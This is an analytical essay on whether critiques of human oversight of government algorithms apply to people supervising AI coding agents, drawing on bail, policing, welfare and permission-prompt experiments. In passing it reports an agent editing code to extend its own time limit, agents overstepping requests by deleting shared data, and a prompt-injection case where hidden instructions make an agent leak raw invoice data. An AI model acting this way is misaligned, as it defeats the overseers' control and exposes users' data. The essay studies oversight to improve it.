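# Does the false-assurance critique of human oversight apply to supervising frontier AI agents?

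## What is the false-assurance critique, and what would it mean for it to carry over?

Many laws and company policies let an organisation use an automated system on condition that a person oversees it. The false-assurance critique is the argument that this condition reassures people without making the system safer. Green (2022) developed the critique in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which covers the software that courts, welfare agencies and police forces use to score and sort people. Since then, companies have begun selling AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves while a person is nominally in charge. Researchers have started to apply the same argument to human supervision of these agents.

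Those people do rather different work from the officials Green had in mind. One such official is a judge in a US county that uses the Public Safety Assessment, who must decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. The tool adds up points for nine factors and converts the totals into scores from 1 to 6. In the point table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), two missed court dates in the past two years are worth four points, enough on their own for a 4 on the risk of failing to appear. The organization also gives a sample of what the judge reads, with a 1 for failure to appear and a 2 for new arrests, alongside "success rates" of 89% and 85%. The Arnold Foundation stresses in *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* that the final decision always belongs to the judge.

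Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, sometimes stops partway through a job to show the developer a permission prompt, which is a request to approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it. An action that can't go ahead without approval is a gated action. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows the command `npm test` with the description "Run the test suite" and asks whether to proceed. The developer can approve once, approve and not be asked again about this command, approve and let software do the reviewing from now on, or refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from such prompts.

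### Green's argument

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about disputed risk-assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. He uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. His example is a judge using a risk score.

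Green found three approaches to oversight in the documents, which he orders from least to most strict. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The template is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which with some exceptions gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions when the effects on them are legal or similarly serious. Green thinks this restriction protects very few people, because most of the contested government algorithms already involve an official, and an agency can avoid the rule by adding one who rubber-stamps the output.

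Fourteen documents rely on human discretion, the official's freedom to overrule the machine. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took the same approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The other seven documents call for "meaningful" human input. Together they suggest that a reviewer needs the competence and authority to disagree, an understanding of how the system works, and the habit of weighing everything else relevant to the case. None of them defines "meaningful", so an agency has no standard for judging whether its reviewers qualify.

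Green makes the same two objections to all three approaches. The first is that people can't do the oversight required. He draws on studies of courts, police forces and laboratory volunteers. The best-known mechanism in these studies is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little independent checking. It produces errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. People also overrule good advice. The problem is partly structural, because an agency buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to check the predictions. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

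Green's other objection is that if review doesn't remove the errors, a policy that promises review makes people less cautious without good reason. In *Loomis*, his main example, the court had doubts about the accuracy of COMPAS and about due process, and it answered both by pointing to the judge's oversight. But a COMPAS score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, which is what worried the court in the first place. Green says that if the court would not have allowed COMPAS without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with that oversight.

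The promise of human review also shifts responsibility from the people who build and adopt a tool to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who had himself put the system's error rate at 96%. Green argues that the people who chose to adopt such a tool in Detroit bore more responsibility than the detective who relied on it.

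He wants agencies to bear the burden of proof. He argues that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify in writing why the algorithm belongs in the decision, produce evidence that staff can oversee it, and win public approval. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the person from the decision.

### Three claims that can come apart

The critique contains three claims. The performance claim is that reviewers do not reliably catch the system's errors. The legitimation claim is that the promise of review makes people accept systems they should question. The blame claim is that responsibility for failures falls on the reviewer rather than on those who built or chose the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the reviewer's position after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator protects the technology's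 reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over.

Green mostly derives legitimation and blame from poor performance, and in his examples they do travel together. They needn't.

The performance claim can be true when the claims about false security and blame are not. Suppose reviewers catch almost nothing and everybody knows it. A company might then treat its approval box as a formality and keep its agent away from anything valuable, so it has no false sense of security. If its contract with the vendor also makes the vendor pay for damage regardless of what the user clicked, the blame claim fails too.

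Even if reviewers are good at catching errors, Green says accountability would still shift from agency leaders and vendors to the reviewer, because the reviewer would still be the person nearest to every failure. A developer who stops nine dangerous commands out of ten can take the blame for the tenth, even if someone else decided to give the agent the password. Good review might even strengthen the legitimation claim, because a competent checker makes it harder to oppose systems that are objectionable for reasons other than error. Green's examples include police facial recognition, which critics oppose as surveillance however accurate it gets. In such cases, the assurance about errors is true but still distracts from the main objection.

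The three claims also need different evidence. Performance can be tested by showing reviewers harmful actions and measuring the share they block, called the catch rate. A very low catch rate would settle the claim about performance but not the other two. Testing the claim about legitimation requires finding out whether buyers, regulators or users would have accepted the system without the promise of a reviewer. Evidence about blame can be found in contracts, lawsuits and what companies tell the press after an accident.

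### What an agent is, and how people supervise it

An AI agent is a system that turns a goal into steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser, files or a command line. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe it as a language model joined to an "action layer". The model interprets the request and drafts a plan, which the action layer executes. The plan may change if the agent runs into errors or missing information. The user therefore delegates decisions about how to do the job as well as the work itself. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does.

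One example comes from a computational biology lab, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within tolerance, and anyone who checked only the final number would have accepted it.

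Supervision of such a system takes several forms, and only one of them looks much like the judge's job:

- Approving steps means answering permission prompts before gated actions.
- Watching a run means following the plan and the tool use while the agent works.
- Setting limits beforehand means deciding which folders, services or budgets the agent may touch. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a rule that denies a tool holds in every permission mode.
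- Auditing afterwards means reconstructing what the agent did from its outputs and records.
- Stopping means pausing the agent or shutting it down before an error spreads. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is no help to someone who can't tell what the agent has done.

The forms also blend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the big agent platforms moving beyond a choice between approving and rejecting, towards letting people review a plan, edit a proposed action or redirect an agent mid-task. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often. Looking only at their approvals would therefore give the false impression that they had stopped supervising.

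Green's definition covers judgment at the moment of decision, so his evidence bears directly on approving steps, less directly on watching and stopping, and hardly at all on a limit that software enforces when no one is watching. Such limits can also fail. When the company Sakana AI tested a research agent in 2024, the agent's experiments overran a time limit, and the agent tried to edit the code to extend it.

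The legitimation claim applies more broadly, because companies make promises about oversight as a whole. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" and mentioned both permission requests and the ability to interrupt. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, also covers more than approval.

### What the analogy needs

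Applying Green's critique to agents is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: two domains are alike in known respects, and one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too. Counting the resemblances isn't enough to judge whether such an argument is good. A judge and a developer both see a machine's output and can reject it, but that resemblance alone is weak evidence that the critique carries over.

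Resemblances between two cases matter only if they are connected to the feature in question. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the connection be causal and that nothing essential to it be missing from the new case. In Paul Bartha's later version, the arguer states the connection in the old domain and then looks for a "critical disanalogy", a difference in the new domain that breaks the connection.

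Differences between two cases can also strengthen a conclusion drawn from comparing them. In the encyclopedia's example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold is an obstacle to life.

Whether the performance claim carries over depends on what made the judges and caseworkers fail, and whether the same causes are present when developers supervise agents. Deference to a machine could easily be, but other causes may not. A judge who sees an 85% success rate cannot check it that afternoon, but a developer who knows the system and reads a command that deletes a customer database can see that it is dangerous. Mistaken refusals also do less harm with agents. A developer who wrongly refuses a test run delays the job by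 a few minutes, whereas a judge who wrongly overrides advice to release someone keeps that person in jail.

Several writers have already applied the critique to AI agents. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) places Green's rubber stamps beside automation bias in discussing delegation to agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further, arguing that supervising agents erodes the skills it requires. They rely heavily on older automation research, along with early studies and self-reports from people who use coding agents. This work makes it plausible that the critique carries over, but four differences between the settings still need testing.

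One factor is speed, which should hurt watching and stopping an agent much more than approving its actions. A gated action waits for the developer, as a court hearing waits for the judge, but an agent doesn't wait for someone who is only watching.

The volume of decisions also differs. Each defendant gets one set of scores, while a developer may face hundreds of permission prompts a day, on top of all the actions that never trigger one. Answering so many prompts is expected to cause approval fatigue, a decline in attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because most of the commands are probably harmless and should be approved. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they may be saving their attention for the decisions that seem to matter.

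The cases also differ in how well reviewers can check the work. The officials in Green's critique were checking a system that predicted better than they did, but anyone could follow the arithmetic of a point table. An agent can write code that its reviewer could not have written and may not understand. But Green's rule that checking is harder than doing holds for predictions, which can't be verified until later. A program can be run and tested immediately, so for some tasks checking may be easier than doing.

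The last difference is that a reviewer's approvals may change the agent. A judge's agreement doesn't change how the courtroom scores are calculated, so two missed court dates will still be worth four points after a judge has gone along with every score for a year. But developers commonly train language models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that, if developers count approvals as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and a tired reviewer's habits will shape the next version of the agent. Training might also have the opposite effect if developers reward agents for stopping to ask at the right moment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports measurements by Anthropic suggesting that agents already check in with their users more often as tasks grow more complex.

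## What did studies of welfare, credit and criminal-justice algorithms find?

People who check algorithms fail in two ways, which debates about oversight often treat as one. They follow wrong advice, as when a police officer stops the wrong person because of a bad facial-recognition match, or they override good advice, as when a judge jails a defendant despite an accurate low-risk score. A remedy for one failure can worsen the other, because a more sceptical reviewer will probably reject more good advice too. The catch rate measures only how well reviewers avoid following wrong advice. For a developer supervising an agent, overriding good advice would mean refusing a harmless command.

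### Police following bad matches

Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times. Cameras scanned passers-by, software compared their faces with a watchlist, and officers, usually in a control van, judged each match before colleagues stopped anyone. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six tests for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*.

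The study covered 42 matches made by the software. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the people flagged in the other 26, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that the software had been wrong about 14 of them. The officers' standard was the balance of probability, which meant acting only on matches that were more likely right than wrong, but only 36% of the matches that led to a completed stop were right.

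Nobody checked the identities of the people whose matches officers rejected, so the share of errors that officers caught is uncertain. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, officers caught 16 of 30 known errors, or 53%. If they rejected any correct matches, the true figure is lower. Some of the errors they caught were easy to spot, such as matches between people of different genders.

The officers became more willing to disagree with the matches. They accepted all of the first seven, six of which were wrong, and then rejected 16 of the remaining 35. At an early briefing, an officer described the technology as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Fussey and Murray heard less of this confidence in later tests.

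They describe a "presumption to intervene", which time pressure partly explains. People on a busy street soon walk out of reach, so officers in the van sometimes radioed a description while they were still deliberating, and each time colleagues tried to stop the person. Some of this may have been reasonable, since an identity check is a quick way to find out whether a match is right, though it inconveniences the person stopped.

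Some officers on the street carried handheld devices, partly to double-check decisions made in the van, and in the last test they used them extensively for this. These officers never turned down a stop that staff in the van had ordered, but they did stop people whose matches the staff had rejected. In three cases the staff had been right to reject the match. In another, the person really was on the watchlist, so the staff had overridden a correct match.

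### Judges overriding good advice

US judges often overrule risk scores, and most would make better decisions if they didn't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who saw a recommendation to release or detain each defendant and could overrule it. It is hard to measure how well they overruled it, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

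Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The economists could therefore use the behaviour of the more lenient judges' defendants to help estimate the missing outcomes. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, for example, they would ask how many of those people missed court or were arrested again, and how many would have done so if the algorithm had chosen the 70%.

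By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

The better and worse judges disagreed with the tool about equally often, and over similar defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant committed a serious violent offence on release. Giving every judge the same discretion will therefore produce very different results across courtrooms.

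Some overrides have little to do with how well a judge predicts risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes economist Alex Albright's research on Kentucky, where judges already knew whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. In 2011 the state began recommending no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Just before that, these groups made up 90% of cases, but judges released only 32% of them without money bail. For defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, the recommendation raised such releases by 50%, although it gave judges no new information about risk.

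In Albright's interpretation, the recommendation protected judges by shifting some of the blame for a release that went badly onto the legislature. Everyone can see the judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Judges therefore have a reason to override recommendations to release even if they believe the score. Green cites work by Megan Stevenson and others showing that judges in several US jurisdictions do this often, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

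Sometimes it is unclear whether an override is a mistake. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied Virginia, where a risk tool recommended alternatives to prison or jail for low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Defendants who just qualified for the recommendation got sentences about 23% shorter than those who just missed it. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending.

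One reason was that judges were lenient toward young defendants, who tend to have high risk scores. The tool's introduction raised young people's chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older people's, while full compliance would have raised it by 15. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, though this leniency looks like an error if sentences are judged by reoffending alone. The bail study has better grounds for judging decisions by misconduct alone, because the law requires bail judges to consider only that risk.

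Laboratory studies, where a judge's career and views on punishment play no part, also find that people override algorithms poorly. Green summarises experiments he ran with Chen, in which lay participants made predictions with an algorithm's advice. Advice can make people more accurate, but these participants were usually wrong about when to depart from it. They also showed racial bias in how they used it. A person with an algorithm's advice can therefore be more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the algorithm alone.

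### Hotline staff who caught errors

The main counter-example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of being removed from home reaches 18, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", although staff can still decline one with a supervisor's approval.

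The county later discovered that a technical glitch had fed the tool wrong inputs, often recording a zero where the family had a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the scores shown, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases marked "mandatory", but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Staff decisions followed the risk scores more closely once they had the tool, so they weren't ignoring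 it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Staff heard the original call or its details and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have never worked without a score may not do as well.

This is good evidence that reviewers can catch errors outside a laboratory, but the study counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the same algorithm would have produced with the right inputs. Staff could correct those inputs because they had the missing facts. The study is much weaker evidence that they could catch the errors of a model that had the right facts but weighed them badly. Even when the "mandatory" mark was wrong, staff followed it more than half the time.

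### Lenders and recruiters

Both kinds of failure appear together in an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Another 528 people had earlier played the applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to repay. The professionals saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

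Some professionals worked alone, and others got advice from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. Those with advice followed the two systems equally, but not very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI's recommendations.

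Professionals working alone favoured women, but those given the generic AI's biased advice favoured men. They ignored advice that would have made them money, yet still adopted its bias. However, they were paid for finding productive applicants and not for being fair, so the experiment doesn't show that they tried to prevent discrimination and failed.

Field evidence from lending is more encouraging, though it depends on what the loan officer knows. In a randomised experiment in car lending, *Rise of the Machines* found that algorithmic decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier, more complicated ones. This raises doubts about the division of labour described in HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an interview-based study of German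 banks, where software approves or rejects the clear cases and sends the unclear ones to a human analyst.

However, the analyst may have information that the software lacks. One adviser told HIIG about parents on parental leave who got a mortgage only because a colleague processed the application manually. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage at a small-business lender. Loan officers there added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they collected and used "soft" information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record in a standard form. They added less when they were mentally tired or averse to the algorithm. As in Allegheny, reviewers were most useful when they had information that the algorithm lacked.

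### Why explanations and training helped little

Green cites experiments in which explaining an algorithm's predictions did not help people use them better, and sometimes made people trust wrong ones more. Explanations increased people's trust in recommendations even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the system worked. In another study he cites, making a model transparent left people worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

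The Allegheny glitch shows one reason for this. Even if staff had read an accurate explanation that a clean family history had lowered the score, they would still have needed the county's records to learn that the history wasn't clean. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that displaying the inputs might have exposed the glitch, but might also have made staff less likely to look at the original records.

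Gaudeul and colleagues showed the professionals how each characteristic had counted for or against an applicant. They also warned users of the generic AI in advance that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those users still followed it as often as others followed the fair AI.

Training has a mixed record. According to Green, automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, despite an explanation and several rounds of practice. The London officers did start rejecting matches, perhaps because they soon learned from an identity check when they had been wrong. But the police also changed equipment, locations and watchlists between tests, so feedback may not be the reason.

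ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations rather than accept them automatically. Such encouragement is useful for people who defer too much, but it would probably have worsened the decisions of most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied.

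### How two courts treated human discretion

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion and also required that they receive a list of concerns about COMPAS along with its risk score. Green points out that this gave judges conflicting guidance, since the court also praised risk assessments for their accuracy. A judge who reads that a score is useful but possibly biased still doesn't know whether it is wrong about a particular defendant.

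The Wisconsin court treated the power to disagree as if it came with the ability to tell when disagreement was right. All the judges in the bail study had that power, but only one in ten used it well. The court ruled seven years before the study, so it didn't have this evidence.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the risk score. It is hard for anyone, including the trial judge, to know whether that is true. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk in simulated cases, and he notes that people often don't recognise such changes in their own decisions.

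The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Having a bank employee make the final decision therefore doesn't necessarily avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, cites the case as one of two that linked fairness to human intervention.

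The SCHUFA ruling makes nominal human approval less useful as a legal defence, because its test is how much the score influences the outcome. It doesn't establish that more human influence produces better outcomes. A lender could meet the test by letting staff override scores freely, but the staff might do so as badly as most of the bail judges did. The GDPR also offers human intervention as a safeguard for people subject to automated decisions, but the reviewer may not notice what is wrong with the case.

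### Which conditions change with AI agents

The studies mostly share six conditions that could affect how well people review algorithms' outputs. The London study differs in how much time reviewers had, because officers often had to decide before someone walked away. AI agents change some of these conditions more than others.

| Condition | In the older studies | Does an AI agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
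| One recommendation per case | The reviewer sees one score, match or grade for each person | Yes. A single task can involve many proposed actions |
| Minutes or more to decide | Usually, except for the police in London | Partly. A gated action waits for an answer, but other actions don't |
| A fixed algorithm | Disagreeing with one score doesn't change how the tool calculates the next | Yes. An agent can revise its plan after a refusal, and developers may later train it on approvals |
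| A reviewer with facts that the tool lacks | Often, such as details from a hotline call or a borrower's circumstances | Partly. Users know what they want, but the agent may have read files that they haven't |
| Disputed right answers | Often, as with leniency for young defendants | Partly. A deleted database is plainly a mistake, but people may disagree about a plan |
| A person takes the final action | An officer makes the stop, or a judge sets bail | Yes. The agent carries out the action itself |

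## How often do people catch a dangerous action when an agent asks for approval?

Anthropic published the most direct test of the performance claim for agents in August 2026, in an article announcing that Claude Code would start in "auto mode" by default for most subscribers. In this mode, another AI model reviews the agent's actions and approves or blocks them in place of the user.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

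The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The software's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to make the swap. If it made the swap after a set time, the testers who had answered 50 or more prompts would include more people who rush.

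The drop could also happen without anyone getting tired. Fifty harmless prompts in a row are decent evidence that the next one is harmless too. The London police officers became more sceptical of face matches over time, but they kept learning from identity checks that matches were wrong. Anthropic's testers had no such feedback. A break might restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it would do little for someone who had learned to expect harmless prompts.

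### What a person adds to the software

Anthropic also compared the two reviewers command by command. The software blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked six that the software allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Software allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

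If either the person or the software could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the software would have caught alone (89.0%) and 76 points more than the person would have caught alone.

People caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the software missed. They caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, so they should have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes were unrelated to the software's. The commands that the software missed seem to have been hard for people to spot too. Hotline staff in Allegheny County could make up for the risk tool's errors because they had information that the tool lacked, but testers working on unfamiliar code had no such information.

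These calculations are only rough, because the person and the software judged the commands separately. If people reviewed only what the software had let through, dangerous prompts would be about nine times rarer. People might also assume that the software had already checked the prompts, and so might catch fewer than six. But if the software also spared them most of the harmless prompts, they might pay more attention to the rest and catch more.

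Who makes the final decision also matters. If the software could only refer commands to a person to decide, and the referral didn't change people's decisions, the pair would stop only the 137 commands that both had blocked, or 13.0%.

In one part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 44 people supervised a simulated agent alongside a model that let some actions run and referred others to them for approval. The model referred all seven actions that went beyond the user's request, and the participants approved 46% of these.

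### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and they might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Some practitioners say they relax in such conditions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 31% said they were more careful with requests at work than on personal projects. The experiment may therefore understate how often developers catch dangerous actions when working on their own code.

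Higher stakes don't reliably bring closer review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, including 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Those 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

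Because each person saw only one planted command, the result also doesn't show how the catch rate varies between people. It would be the same whether everyone caught about one command in seven or one person in seven caught everything and the rest caught nothing. An employer would want to know which is true, because in the second case it could look for the good reviewers. The bail results suggest that people do differ, since one in ten judges overrode the algorithm well.

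Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either reviewer blocked in the experiment. This matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have a catch rate of 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) does report a false-alarm rate for an earlier version of the software, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. The 89% is therefore unlikely to come from blocking indiscriminately.

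The planted commands were "clearly dangerous", which should have made them easier to catch than many real ones. The earlier article describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" and deleted copies of the code on a shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The software missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic's staff had refused some of the actions in that set, so people do sometimes catch them. Anthropic wrote that switching to the software was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

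Anthropic also had a product to justify. Its article reports that auto-mode users at companies ship about 25% more code changes. It doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether the choice of commands favored the software. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the next day that the software was better than constantly asking people for approval, but still let 11% through. He wanted more independent confirmation of the article's other main result, on resistance to hidden instructions in web pages and files.

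These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands any particular developer would catch. But the permission prompt is probably still an inadequate safeguard. Even if careful people working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss 59%.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic has some evidence from work with real stakes. It studied Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how much harm the agent did in each session, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, would rate a 7.

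Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 for severity and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged those 24 among 380 sessions under manual approval and among 1,000 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions or explain what triggers a flag.

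Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. Users who followed this advice would have approved actions manually in the sessions where an agent could harm those systems, so the software could look safer partly because it handled less risky work.

Some of the harmful actions may never have triggered an approval prompt, because users can approve whole classes of commands in advance. The comparison still shows that serious, unrequested harm happens in sessions with manual approval, but it is weak evidence about how much of that harm the software would have prevented.

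### Why other experiments found higher catch rates

People caught far more in two experiments where reviewing was their only task. Yan recruited 113 Americans who didn't work in software and had them supervise an agent through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions overreached, and the other 11 served the user's goals. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

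Not all of the unrequested actions were dangerous. In that group, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. In some of the approvals counted as misses, people were probably accepting help they hadn't thought to ask for.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Someone who reads the request carefully could still approve it, because the problem is how the agent made the file.

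Hossain and colleagues varied what reviewers could see. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 32.5% when they also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. When the same facts came with a statement of the action's overall effect, linked to the steps behind it, the rate was 24.2%, but this further drop is small enough to be chance. The clearer benefit came from showing people the details, instructions and log.

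| Experiment | Bad actions | Share of bad actions blocked | Share of other actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding with an agent | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked history and overall effect | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 85.8% |

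Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the fullest one. At 100 prompts a day, reviewing would take about 27 minutes with the conventional prompt and 55 with the fullest. People might not keep reading that carefully for long, and nobody in this study made more than 12 decisions after two practice rounds.

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the rarity of bad actions probably explains part of the gap. People who keep seeing suspicious requests have a reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers each saw one, sometimes after dozens of harmless prompts. They also had code to write, whereas the other participants only had to review. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who use agents must pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. A working developer is more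 like Anthropic's testers in both respects.

People also noticed little in another experiment where they had work to do. For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate, with help from agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem. Interrupting people with an alert when the agent's output looked suspicious raised this to 25%. One participant explained that they had been "more focused on solving problems".

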